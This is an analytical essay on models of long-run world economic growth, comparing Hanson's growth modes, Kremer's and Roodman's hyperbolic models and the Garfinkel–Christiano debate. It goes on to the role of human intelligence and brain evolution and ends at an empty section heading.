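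Hanson suspects that networks of specialists, who exchanged knowledge about farming and later about other subjects, drove the Industrial Revolution in Britain. Such networks are hard to imagine without writing. As weak support for his guess, he points out that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, long before world output grew that fast. For farming, he guesses that domesticated plants and animals carried innovations within them, so that a better seed could open up new territory. For early humans, he suggests that the cause was mental abilities that made it easier to pass on new behaviour through culture.

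His comparison is also uneven because writing and plastics are single innovations, or nearly so, while farming and industry each consist of thousands that accumulated over centuries. The steam engine can't rank as high on its own as the industrial mode it belongs to. A large group of inventions will usually affect growth more than any one member, whichever inventions belong to it.

### How much the fit proves

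The model describes at most three growth modes and two transitions between them, or three transitions if the earlier growth of animal brains counts as a mode. Each version has eight adjustable numbers. The sum model has a size and a doubling time for each of four terms, while the CES model has these for three terms, plus a value of $a$ for each of the two transitions. For the hunting period, two of these numbers are fitted to two early estimates and the figure for 10,000 BC, so almost any data would have produced a good fit.

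Hanson also noticed that the largest errors came from fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years. When one estimate lies above the curve, its neighbours tend to as well, so 54 data points contain much less information than 54 independent observations. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman says that Hanson never measured the quality of fit systematically, and he finds the same fault in nearly all such research. Roodman still finds it quite plausible that growth accelerated in episodes.

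Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) found that a single change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as steady acceleration. In reply, the researcher Paul Christiano objected that three exponentials need many more adjustable numbers than a continuous curve and fit the data after 1500 very badly. Hanson's own results support the objection about fit for a plain sum of three exponentials, since he needed either a fourth term or the CES formula to describe those centuries.

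Garfinkel answered that a change of era needn't look like two exponentials added together, because industry spread unevenly between countries. He relied more on differences in how people lived. Nomadic foragers could not accumulate much capital. In farming societies, most energy came from plants and muscle, most people had no education, and organised research contributed almost nothing to growth. These differences are good reasons to see the periods as distinct, but they don't establish that growth was constant within each one.

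Early modern England is hard to fit into the model. A participant in the discussion of *Phase transitions and AGI* cites estimates that the British economy grew by an average of 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781, doubling about every 116 years. That is nearly eight times as fast as Hanson's farming mode, but far below the 12% a year implied by a doubling time of 6.3 years. The essay's author, who had defended distinct periods, conceded that the picture was less clear than he had thought.

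The date of 2020 for industry is also strange. Hanson defines it as the year the industrial term becomes larger than the farming term. He admits that this forces him to count much of the non-farming economy of 2000 in the "old" mode. The essay suggests that the late date reflects the slow spread of industry from Britain and the Netherlands to the rest of the world. That would explain why a world average changed slowly, but Britain's own growth also took more than a century to accelerate.

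Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, raises a more basic objection. Because every term exists from the start, the model implies that the growth processes behind farming and industry were already at work among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. Oddly, the CES version also implies that if the industrial term doubled every 6.3 years, it was smaller before about 1835 than the output needed to keep one person alive.

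The terms are therefore best treated as a way of describing the curve, not as real parts of the economy. Hanson suggests that faster growth did not begin earlier because a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. The idea is reasonable, but the equations he fitted don't include it.

Archaeological evidence doesn't settle the matter either. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson says his hypothesis implies a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago to nearly full farming speed about 5,000 years ago. He counts signs of settled life at a 20,000-year-old site in Jordan in its favour, but a model of continuous acceleration would also predict such early signs. In the CES version, output was still growing at almost exactly the hunting rate in 10,000 BC, which is hard to reconcile with an acceleration that had by then lasted about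 90,000 years.

### Forecasts that have come due

Hanson tested both versions by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting the twentieth century. World output grew 37-fold, on De Long's preferred series. The sum model predicted 35-fold growth and the CES model only 22-fold, mainly because the CES model put the change to industry in about 2060 instead of 2020. The CES model gave the worse forecast even though Hanson preferred it and it fitted the whole series slightly better. Its estimate of the eventual doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3, so he concluded that the model was better at estimating growth rates than dates.

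Later growth casts doubt on that conclusion, because it has not so far accelerated towards the 6.3-year doubling time as expected. According to Roodman, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, but the CES parameters imply that it should have grown by a factor of about 2.7. Allowing for new goods at De Long's rate raises the actual factor only to about 2.3. For 2026, the parameters imply growth of nearly 6%, almost twice the International Monetary Fund's forecast of 3.1%.

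Hanson also used the past modes to estimate when the next one might begin. If industry lasts for as many doublings of output as farming or hunting did, its end falls in 1976 or 1996 under the CES model, both already past when he made the calculation. Counting each term's doublings during the period when it was dominant gives 2067 and 2075 instead. The sum model gives 1963, 2032 and 2066.

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson wrote that by one count "we seem already overdue for another transition", and that a comparison with brain growth gives a date around 2075. He presented the dates as samples from an unknown range, so one passing without a transition doesn't refute him. Because the dates span more than a century, his forecast of a new growth mode is very hard to test.

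Hanson's prediction for the speed of the next mode also changed as he revised the paper. The September 1998 abstract, on his page *The Economics of Science Fiction*, gives a doubling time of one month at the shortest. In the May 2000 revision, the CES model gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks and the sum model gives about 2.6 weeks to 4 years. These figures all assume that the next speed-up will resemble earlier ones. Holden Karnofsky, who takes explosive growth seriously, concedes in *A note on historical economic growth* that there is no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern.

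## World output as one continuous acceleration

An alternative to Hanson's theory of separate growth modes is that growth sped up gradually over thousands of years, because more people produced more ideas and better ideas allowed the world to feed more people. On this view, farming and industry are two periods in a single process.

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to 2,000 years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that Roodman takes to be a joke. World population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by about half by 2020. But the curve had fitted the previous 2,000 years well, and economists later found a possible explanation for this.

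### How people and ideas feed each other

Any number of people can use an idea at once. A better plough takes the same work to invent whether a thousand farmers copy it or a million. A large population also has more inventors than a small one. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) combines these two observations with a Malthusian model of the economy.

In Kremer's model, output $Y$ depends on technology $A$, population $p$ and a fixed amount of land, which he sets to 1:

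$$Y = A\,p^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, so output per person falls as more people share the land. Population adjusts until output per person returns to the subsistence level $\bar{y}$. Setting $A p^{\alpha-1} = \bar{y}$ and solving for population gives

$$p = \left(\frac{A}{\bar{y}}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Population therefore grows at $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the growth rate of technology. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, technology grows in proportion to the number of people. With $g$ for research productivity per person, and a dot for change per year, the two steps combine as follows:

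$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = g\,p \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\dot{p}}{p} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p$$

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises in proportion to size, so a population twice as large grows at twice the rate.

The population that matters in the model is everyone who can eventually learn from everyone else, so the model doesn't imply that populous countries should be rich. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but Kremer points out that it can use ideas from the whole world and has the skills and institutions to do so.

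### Kremer's evidence

Kremer compared population with its later growth rate in 37 periods since one million BC. Each additional billion people was associated with population growth about 0.52 percentage points a year faster. That relationship implies growth of about 0.05% a year for a population of 100 million.

Most of the population figures are guesses, but Kremer argues that random errors would tend to hide the pattern of larger populations growing faster. If an estimate is too low, growth in the following period looks too fast, which makes small populations appear to grow quickly. He also found the pattern in three other published series, but these share much of the same guesswork, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be.

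He tested for a break at the Industrial Revolution and found none in 1800 when he used all the data. He could find one when he ended the data at 1960, before population growth slowed. He thought it plausible that inventors had become more productive around 1800.

A second test, which does not require ancient population figures, compares several regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. Until then, these regions had shared technology. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by 1500, when European voyages restored contact.

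| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 |

The four inhabited regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. Kremer puts the chance of that at 1 in 24 if population had no effect on technology. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

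This evidence is more persuasive than the long population series because it compares places with separate histories. Still, four regions make a small sample. The Old World also had more large animals that people could domesticate, which would produce much the same order even if population had no effect on ideas.

### One equation for the whole curve

Roodman applies the same reasoning to world output. Leaving out random shocks and a small term for depreciation, his equation is

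$$\text{growth rate} = s \times y^{B}.$$

Here $y$ is world output, $s$ is a constant and $B$ sets how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by $2^B$. The table shows three economies that start out growing at 1% a year.

| $B$ | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time until output is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
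| 0 | 69 years | 69 years | 69 years | never |
| 0.55 | 58 years | 39 years | 27 years | 182 years |
| 1 | 50 years | 25 years | 12.5 years | 100 years |

If $B$ is 0, growth is exponential, as in each of Hanson's modes. If $B$ is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, as in Kremer's simplest model. Whenever $B$ is above 0, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and output becomes infinite on a definite date.

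Roodman estimated $B$ from world output between 10,000 BC and 2019. He began in 10,000 BC because earlier figures are especially conjectural and because he wanted to stay within the era of language, which he dates to the last 40,000 to 50,000 years. Before language, a new technique may have spread no faster than its inventor's descendants.

Roodman also allowed for chance. At every moment a random shock can raise or lower output, and because growth depends on the level of output, each shock affects all later growth. He borrowed the mathematics from models of share prices. Of twenty simulated histories that started in 10,000 BC, one reached infinite output before 3000 BC, while others had not reached it by AD 5000.

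Roodman estimated $B$ at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulations. That is a close fit, but he had chosen the model's parameters to match the same data.

A harder test is to fit the model to the data up to one date and forecast output at the next. Roodman did this for 14 dates between 1600 and 2019. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, even though each forecast took account of earlier growth. If the model were right, the chance of any three given consecutive results all being above the 90th percentile would be about one in a thousand. Output at the four latest dates was low relative to the forecasts, because growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts.

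Roodman set out to test whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions could be random variation around a single trend. His test suggests that the industrial revolution could not, and he concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

### Why the model predicts infinite output

Starting from output in 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the model, the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in $10^{69}$. No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so this near-certainty must come from the model's assumptions.

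One of those assumptions is that ideas spread around the world instantly and in infinitely small steps. Roodman gives an example with whole steps instead. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, physical capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, it adds the previous generation's output to the stock of every input. Output rises from 1 to 4, then to 36, then to 1,764. Growth keeps accelerating, but output never becomes infinite.

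The basic model also omits natural resources. When Roodman added a stock of resources that production uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He reads the model's forecast of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could surge or crash.

The date itself is also fragile. With random shocks ignored, the time left until infinite output is

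$$\frac{1}{B \times \text{current growth rate}}.$$

The model's date for infinite output, 2047, implies that the economy was growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual growth averaged 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. The model predicts growth only from the size of the economy, not from its recent growth rate. Putting the International Monetary Fund's 3.1% growth forecast for 2026 into the formula, with the same value of $B$, moves the date to about 2085.

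The gap has widened since Roodman made his estimate. His curve implies growth of nearly 9% in 2026, almost three times the forecast. The technical version of his study appeared online in May 2026, but he wrote it in June 2020 and its data end in 2019, so it does not test the curve against more recent growth.

### What one feedback does to the ranking

If the same feedback drove the whole curve, agriculture and industry are names for parts of it, and we can't use the speed-up factor to credit either one separately with the acceleration. On Roodman's curve, the speed-up between any two dates equals the output multiple raised to the power $B$. Growth therefore becomes about 12.6 times as fast whenever output grows 100-fold, whether people were taking up farming or building railways at the time.

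An invention can still make a difference by bringing later growth forward. Suppose the world had lacked an invention that accounted for a tenth of its output. On Roodman's curve, a 10% smaller economy takes about 6% longer to reach infinite output. The delay would have been around 420 years in 5000 BC, when about 7,000 years remained, and about nine years in 1900. On the continuous account, an early invention therefore matters much more than a later one with the same share of output, although neither changes the pace of growth.

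Other models also produce a sudden-looking take-off without a special cause. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) presents a growth model in which living standards barely rise for thousands of years, even as technology improves and the population grows, and then climb sharply.

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, go further and treat the time and place of the Industrial Revolution as largely accidental. In their model, people create new goods by modifying one existing good or combining up to four. Fifty kinds of goods can form about 230,000 groups of four, while a hundred can form about 3.9 million, 17 times as many. Even if only a tiny, constant share of combinations works, the number of goods rises slowly for a very long time and then explodes.

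Koppl and colleagues chose the share of successful combinations to match world output since AD 1 and took population from historical estimates, so their fit doesn't show that technology developed in this way. But their model shows that an unchanging process can produce a curve of this shape, so the shape is poor evidence for a special cause.

Human intelligence is harder to treat as part of this acceleration. The feedback works only if people can invent things and copy one another, so whatever gave them those abilities came before the feedback.

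### Did industrialisation change the path at all?

A stronger version of the continuous account denies that industrialisation had any effect on the path of growth. Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, fitted a hyperbola to Maddison's estimates of world output:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{a - kt}$$

This is Roodman's equation with $B = 1$ and no randomness. Here $t$ is the year and $S$ is output in billions of 1990 international dollars. The fitted values are $a = 0.01684$ and $k = 0.000008539$, which make output infinite in 1972.

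Nielsen plots $1/S$ instead of $S$, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that slopes downwards. Maddison's figures lie close to such a line from AD 1000 until about 1955, when growth fell below the curve. Nielsen concludes that there was never a take-off and that the Industrial Revolution did not change the path.

The next table compares Nielsen's curve with the estimates he used.

| Year | Nielsen's curve ($ billion) | Maddison's estimate ($ billion) | Estimate compared with curve |
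|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 105 | 77% higher |
| 1000 | 120 | 121 | about equal |
| 1500 | 248 | 248 | equal |
| 1700 | 430 | 371 | 14% lower |
| 1820 | 770 | 694 | 10% lower |
| 1913 | 1,981 | 2,733 | 38% higher |
| 1950 | 5,292 | 5,336 | 1% higher |

Output was below the curve when industrialisation began and well above it by 1913. Between those dates it grew by about 1.5% a year, while the curve implies about 1.0%. Roodman also found unusually fast growth in the same period in his test.

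Nielsen plots the reciprocal of output, $1/S$, which hides the difference because large outputs crowd together near zero. The 38% gap in 1913 takes up less than 1% of the height of a chart that starts at the curve's value for AD 1. Nielsen notes that taking reciprocals magnifies errors in small values, but it also shrinks errors in large values, such as those of the industrial period.

Nielsen's regional results don't support a single path either. African growth switched to a much steeper hyperbola around 1820, which he attributes to colonisation. Latin American growth switched between 1500 and 1600, around the time of the Spanish conquest. The curve for Western Europe reaches infinity in 1929 and Asia's in 2040. Hyperbolas that reach infinity in different years don't add up to another hyperbola, so the close fit for the world as a whole looks partly accidental.

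Nielsen is right that total output was growing long before 1750, but that doesn't show that industry made no difference, even if the world had stayed exactly on the curve. Without steam power and factories, growth might have fallen below the curve much earlier than 1955.

*Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (AI Impacts, 2020) plots the doubling time of output against the size of the economy, and the Industrial Revolution also falls almost exactly on trend in this chart. AI Impacts calls the analysis very crude and takes no position on the question.

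### Garfinkel's case against continuous acceleration

The main challenge to Kremer is Garfinkel's 2020 review, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, in which he asked whether growth was already accelerating before industrialisation. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for the years between 10,000 BC and 400 BC ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

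Garfinkel tested the figures anyway, by fitting an equation like Roodman's to population. Using data up to 1700, he estimated that the exponent was between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1, but it includes both zero, which means steady exponential growth, and values that imply a fairly strong acceleration. The exponent became clearly greater than zero only when he extended the data to around 1750.

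When he gave longer periods more weight, acceleration did appear earlier. That result depended mainly on the period from 10,000 BC to 5000 BC, and it disappeared when he left that period out.

Including the industrial era makes the test much less useful. Garfinkel points out that a population with no growth until 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards would also yield an exponent above zero. Kremer's result for all of history is therefore consistent with either a long acceleration or a single jump in the growth rate.

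Garfinkel also looked at newer population series that archaeologists build by counting radiocarbon-dated remains, such as bones and charcoal. Many show a burst of growth within a few thousand years, often when intensive farming began in a region, after which population levelled off or fell. This looks more like a series of steps than a smooth acceleration. But changes in how people live also affect what remains they leave, and Garfinkel put the chance that the series are no help in choosing between the two accounts at roughly one in three.

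Garfinkel's finding that a single industrial transition fits at least as well rests mainly on how little anyone knows about earlier growth rates. Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether $B$ equals 1, even though any value above 0 leads to infinite output. Garfinkel accepted this criticism, which weakens his case against acceleration in general but not against Kremer's particular figures.

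### Christiano's reply

In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to show acceleration. He still considered a continuous curve more plausible than two sudden jumps, which he argued are no more likely, before looking at the data, than one noisy acceleration. He also objected to the number of parameters in the model with two jumps and its poor fit after 1500.

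He thinks people take the jumps seriously only because farming and industry are popularly seen as revolutions. He finds it inconsistent to rely on that popular view when choosing a theory while dismissing population figures as guesswork. Garfinkel replied that historians' accounts rest on much more than estimates of world output, though he agreed that the historians' evidence is also far from great.

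Christiano also argued from compounding that growth must have accelerated at some point before 1700. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have increased it about 13,000-fold, which nobody believes.

The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the population figure for AD 1. Kremer's series has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 610 million in 1700, so growth was twice as fast after AD 1 as before. If the United Nations' estimate of 300 million replaces the 170 million, growth is about 0.04% a year in both periods, with no acceleration. Christiano himself noted that if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, growth at the same rate would give a plausible 100-fold increase over the preceding 10,000 years.

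Christiano and Garfinkel disagree partly because they ask different questions. Christiano mainly wants to know how likely growth is to accelerate again, so he measures history in doublings of output, which gives the years after 1500 a lot of weight. Garfinkel wants to know whether Kremer explained the Industrial Revolution, so he looks at what happened before it. A ranking of innovations depends on the answer to Garfinkel's question, because industry deserves separate credit only if it departed from an earlier trend.

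### The case for distinct phases

Defenders of distinct phases point out that industrial societies moved into cities, had fewer children and adopted new forms of government, all within a few generations, and that a curve of total output shows none of this. They also see a pattern in Roodman's errors that fits a shift to a faster but steady rate of growth. After such a shift, a model of continuous acceleration would first underestimate growth and later overestimate it. From 1820 to 1913 output was higher than Roodman's model predicted, and from 1990 it was lower.

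Geography is another difficulty for the continuous account. In an addendum to *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel notes that China had about 30 times as many people as Britain and was similarly advanced, yet Britain produced far more than its share of the key inventions. Much of China's earlier growth came from new crops and reclaimed land, and less from better machines.

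Kremer's theory is partly compatible with this, because it concerns populations that exchange ideas and doesn't predict which country will lead. Christiano likewise treats Britain's lead as noise. He thinks China would probably have industrialised within a few centuries, which is a short time in a model covering ten thousand years. Garfinkel answers that almost all economic historians agree that China was not heading for an industrial revolution at the time.

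In Garfinkel's summary, the economic historian Robert Allen explains how a distinct transition could work. Expanding trade raised wages in England, where coal was unusually cheap, so employers there had more reason than those elsewhere to replace workers with coal-burning machines. Trade and manufacturing also spread literacy, which helped people improve the machines, and growth then began to sustain itself.

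Christiano objects that a long list of causes explains a sudden change poorly, since causes that vary independently should produce gradual change. Garfinkel replies that the causes needn't be independent, because one may set off the next, as in Allen's account. He admits that these explanations are never fully satisfying.

Garfinkel also extends Kremer's theory to what he calls an unfair extreme. He imagines the world of 10,000 BC on a much larger planet, with as many foragers as there are people today. The theory suggests that they would soon be inventing things and that their economy would grow faster than the modern one does. Anyone who finds that absurd believes that something besides the number of people makes modern growth fast.

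Roodman answers that "technology" in these models covers anything that raises output from the same inputs, including institutions and culture. That makes the theory more believable but less informative about causes, since almost any change that raises output then counts as technology.

Roodman's test and Maddison's figures show growth after 1820 that a smooth curve does not predict, which is good evidence for a break in the nineteenth century. The case for an earlier break is undecided, because the figures before 1700 are too poor to show whether growth was accelerating or steady.

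### Why growth in leading economies stopped accelerating

Growth in output per person has been steady in the United States since the nineteenth century. In Britain, growth accelerated for longer, with output per person roughly doubling in the nineteenth century and rising about fivefold in the twentieth. Since about 1900, however, growth in the leading economies has had no lasting acceleration. Total world output kept accelerating until around the middle of the twentieth century, partly because population grew faster and poorer countries were catching up.

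Those who believe growth came in distinct phases see steady growth as the normal state of an industrial economy after the transition. This explanation suits the general idea of phases better than it suits Hanson's preferred fit, in which growth should still be rising towards a much higher rate.

Kremer supplied part of the extra explanation that the continuous account needs. When technology improves faster than population can respond, income per person rises. Above a certain income, people have fewer children, so better technology no longer leads to ever faster population growth. His extended model therefore predicts that population growth will level off and then decline, as it has since the late 1960s.

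Slower population growth can't be the whole explanation, because the number of people still rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 5.3 billion in 1990. In Kremer's simplest model, technology should have been improving more than three times as fast by the end of that period. Kremer therefore also considers an equation proposed by Jones, in which earlier discoveries can make new ones harder to find:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \frac{g\,p}{A^{1-\phi}}$$

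If $\phi$ is less than 1, a fixed number of inventors produces slower and slower percentage gains. When population grows at a steady rate $n$, technological growth settles at $n/(1-\phi)$. With $\phi = 0.5$, population growth of 1% a year supports technological growth of 2% a year. The number of inventors must therefore keep rising just to hold technological growth constant. The equation still produces acceleration in a Malthusian economy, because there better technology makes the population grow faster.

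Roodman doubts that population growth explains why output per person has grown so steadily. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in output per person barely changed. But Americans also use ideas from abroad, so by Kremer's reasoning world population is the better measure, and its growth rate rose until 1968. A larger share of people working in research could also have offset slower population growth, though that share can't rise forever.

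Roodman leaves open whether the steady growth is a lasting change or a pause of a century or so. If Jones's equation is right and nothing replaces the missing population growth, output per person in the leading economies should eventually grow more slowly than it does now.

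## Measuring the effect of human intelligence

The case for ranking human intelligence first is that farming, writing and the steam engine all needed people who could plan and learn, and no other species has an economy. DeLong, in *Do Birds Do It Much Better?*, treats markets as a late development for this reason. Adam Smith began *The Wealth of Nations* with a pin factory, but in DeLong's view the factory first required a species whose members could listen, speak and learn from one another.

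This argument shows that growth required intelligence, but not how much growth resulted from intelligence. World output figures are poorly suited to measuring that.

### Why intelligence has no starting point

All three standards of importance require an estimate of output, or of its growth rate, before the innovation. There are at least guesses for farming, but there was no economy to measure before human intelligence. If earlier output counts as zero, any later output is infinitely larger. Hanson's unit for early output, the number of people who could live at subsistence, doesn't solve the problem, because ten thousand apes that feed themselves would produce about as much by this unit as ten thousand early humans.

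Natural selection also worked too gradually to leave a date. Chu (2024), in *Human brain evolution in a Malthusian economy*, gives these approximate brain sizes:

| Species | Lived | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo habilis* | 2.8 to 1.7 million years ago | 550–690 |
| *Homo ergaster* | 2.0 to 1.4 million years ago | 700–900 |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.9 million to 110,000 years ago | 600–1,250 |
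| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000 to 200,000 years ago | 1,100–1,400 |
| Neanderthals | 430,000 to 40,000 years ago | 1,200–1,750 |
| *Homo sapiens* | since about 300,000 years ago | about 1,400 on average |

The gaps between rows make the change look more sudden than it was. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Did the human brain evolve in sudden leaps as current theories suggest?* (2024), brains grew within each species over seven million years and did not jump when one species replaced another. Brain size is an imperfect guide to intelligence, as the large brains of the extinct Neanderthals suggest.

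The measured effect of human intelligence depends largely on when we say it began. Output grew about 480-fold during Hanson's hunting mode, but that mode starts two million years ago, when our ancestors' brains were around half their present size. If human intelligence began with *Homo sapiens*, only about 1.3 of the mode's 8.9 doublings in output came afterwards, which is growth of about 2.5-fold.

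### Hanson's comparison with animal brains

Hanson filled the gap before the hunting economy with a reference mode, the growth of the largest animal brains. He took two trends from a 1983 study of the fossil record. Over the past 550 million years, the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years. Brain volume relative to body volume, raised to the power 2/3, doubled about every 50 million years. Together they give the doubling time $T$ of the largest brains, in millions of years:

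$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{1}{50} + \frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{70} \approx \frac{1}{34}$$

That makes about 16 doublings since animals became common. The hunting economy grew about 150 times as fast, which would place its speed-up factor between those of farming (246) and industry (144) in the same model.

Hanson warns that the growth of brains is "not obviously a growth in world product." He included it only because it seemed the relevant kind of growth before humans spread. Dividing a doubling time for brain tissue by a doubling time for output doesn't measure a speed-up in the growth of either.

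Humans also don't lead the brain-size trend that the reference mode describes. By DeLong's figures, a human brain weighs about 1,300 grams, an elephant's 5,000 and a blue whale's 8,000. Brains in the human line also grew much faster, doubling in roughly two million years by Chu's figures, compared with 34 million for the reference mode.

### What a brain yields and what it costs

DeLong notes that the brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses 20 to 25% of the body's energy at rest. Chu uses a model to work out when a bigger brain helps to find enough extra food to justify the extra energy it uses.

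The model describes a Malthusian economy of foragers on a fixed area of land. Families differ only in brain size $b$. Those with bigger brains gather more food per person, $y$, but they also need more food to stay alive, $\kappa(b)$. The number of children per adult depends on the difference:

$$n = \frac{\gamma}{\rho}\,\bigl(y-\kappa(b)\bigr)$$

Here $\rho$ is the cost of raising a child and $\gamma$ is the weight parents put on having children rather than consuming more themselves. If a bigger brain adds more to $y$ than to $\kappa(b)$, families with bigger brains have more children, and average brain size increases. As the population rises, each person has less land to forage on, so the same increase in brain size yields less extra food.

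In the simplest version, productivity is $1+\theta b$ and the food requirement is $\kappa b$, where $\theta$ measures how much productivity each additional unit of brain adds. Brains then grow to the largest available size if

$$\theta > \frac{\gamma}{\rho}\,\kappa.$$

If the inequality runs the other way, brains eventually shrink to the smallest size.

In the model, stone tools and fire raise $\theta$. A sharp stone is useful only to a hominin clever enough to use it, so its discovery helps big-brained families more than small-brained ones. A discovery can therefore push $\theta$ past the threshold and start brains growing, and the larger brains then raise average productivity further.

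In this account, technology and intelligence each helped to cause the other, and the dates partly support this. The stone tools that Baker describes in *Collective Learning as a Key Concept in Big History* go back 2.6 million years, to before most of the growth in brain size. The first regular hearths on Baker's list are only 790,000 years old, so fire probably came too late to start that growth, though it may have sustained it. The claim that every innovation needed human intelligence therefore holds for the plough but is doubtful for the first stone tools.

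Chu also tests a version in which the food requirement rises with the square of brain size, which makes an intermediate size best. For the best size to rise from that of *Homo habilis* to our own, $\theta$ must increase by between 146% and 1,153%, depending on the food requirement assumed. Chu assumes that each species had the best brain size for its time, and therefore concludes that a rapid improvement in foraging productivity drove the growth of the brain. The simulated curve resembles the fossil record, including an acceleration about 2.5 million years ago, but Chu made $\theta$ rise about 15 times faster from that date. The match therefore shows little more than that the explanation is possible.

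The model is still useful for a ranking because tool quality and brain size can vary separately in it. The table uses Chu's benchmark costs and gives labour and land equal weight in producing food. "Early" tools are the value of $\theta$ at which the *habilis* brain is the best size, and "better" tools are the value at which the modern brain is.

| Tools | Brain | Population | Total food output |
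|---|---|---|---|
| Early | *Habilis* size | 1 | 1 |
| Better | *Habilis* size | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Early | Modern size | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Better | Modern size | 3.4 | 4.6 |

With early tools, a modern brain raises food output by a tenth but lowers the population by a fifth, because each person needs more food. The bigger brain is therefore an improvement when measured by output but not when measured by population, although economists usually infer output from population for this period. With better tools, the modern brain raises both output and population.

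Even the figure in the bottom row is far below Hanson's multiple of 480. Chu holds the land fixed, but people spread across most of the world. Knowledge could also build up without any change in brains.

### The long delay before farming

*Homo sapiens* had brains of about modern size some 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 10,000 years ago, so people lived without it for about 97% of the species' existence. Anyone who credits human intelligence with all later growth has to explain why farming took so long to begin.

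One explanation is that people were not yet as intelligent as they are now. Some archaeologists have suspected a biological change about 50,000 years ago, when art and complex tools seemed to appear suddenly in Europe. The change could have been in the brain's wiring, which skulls don't show. Later finds weakened this idea. *The Revolution That Wasn't*, a 2000 paper by the anthropologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks, traced modern behaviour back about 300,000 years in Africa. *Testing My Growth Model* cites evidence from South Africa that hunters made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought.

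Geography also makes it harder to explain farming by a late change in the brain. By Baker's account, people left Africa about 60,000 years ago and later took up farming separately in Southwest Asia, East Asia and the Americas. A mutation that arose after they dispersed would have had to spread to all these populations or arise in each of them. If it arose before they dispersed, the delay of about 50,000 years before farming still has to be explained.

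The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose work DeLong follows, puts more weight on accumulated culture. In his view, a person alone is not much cleverer than other large-brained animals. Humans differ from these animals because they copy one another so well that each generation can add to what the last one knew. Henrich calls the network of people who share knowledge this way a "collective brain".

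The accumulation of techniques can stall for a very long time if people also forget them. Suppose a network of bands invents one new technique per generation and loses 2% of those it already has. Its stock stops growing at 50 techniques, because it then loses one for each it gains. If ten such networks merge and invent ten techniques per generation, the limit rises to 500, although nobody has become more intelligent.

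Baker gives examples of such losses. In southern Africa, advanced toolmaking traditions appeared at Still Bay about 72,000 years ago and at Howieson's Poort about 64,000 years ago, and both later disappeared. Tasmania's loss of bone tools fits the same pattern. *Phase synchronization between culture and climate forcing* reports that, in a computer model of foragers, culture grew much faster when each generation passed on everything it knew.

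Accumulation also began well before *Homo sapiens*. About 750,000 years ago, people at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel kept hearths, caught at least nine types of fish and made tools from slabs they carried in from a distant quarry. They had to learn these skills from other people.

Culture explains the timing of agriculture less well. Groups in several parts of the world, with little or no contact, began farming within a few thousand years of one another, after living without it for many times as long. Baker dates herding in Southwest Asia to between 11,000 and 12,000 years ago, crops there to about a thousand years later, and the first domesticated plants in East Asia and the Americas to about 8,000 years ago. A shared change in conditions would account for this timing. The last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, and the climate became warmer and steadier.

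Climate alone can't explain when farming began either. The period around 125,000 years ago was at least as warm as today, and people with modern-sized brains did not farm then. The most likely explanation is that the climate was favourable twice, but there were enough people with enough accumulated knowledge only the second time. Intelligence was necessary, but it explains little about the timing, because brain size barely changed between the two periods.

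### How many foragers there were

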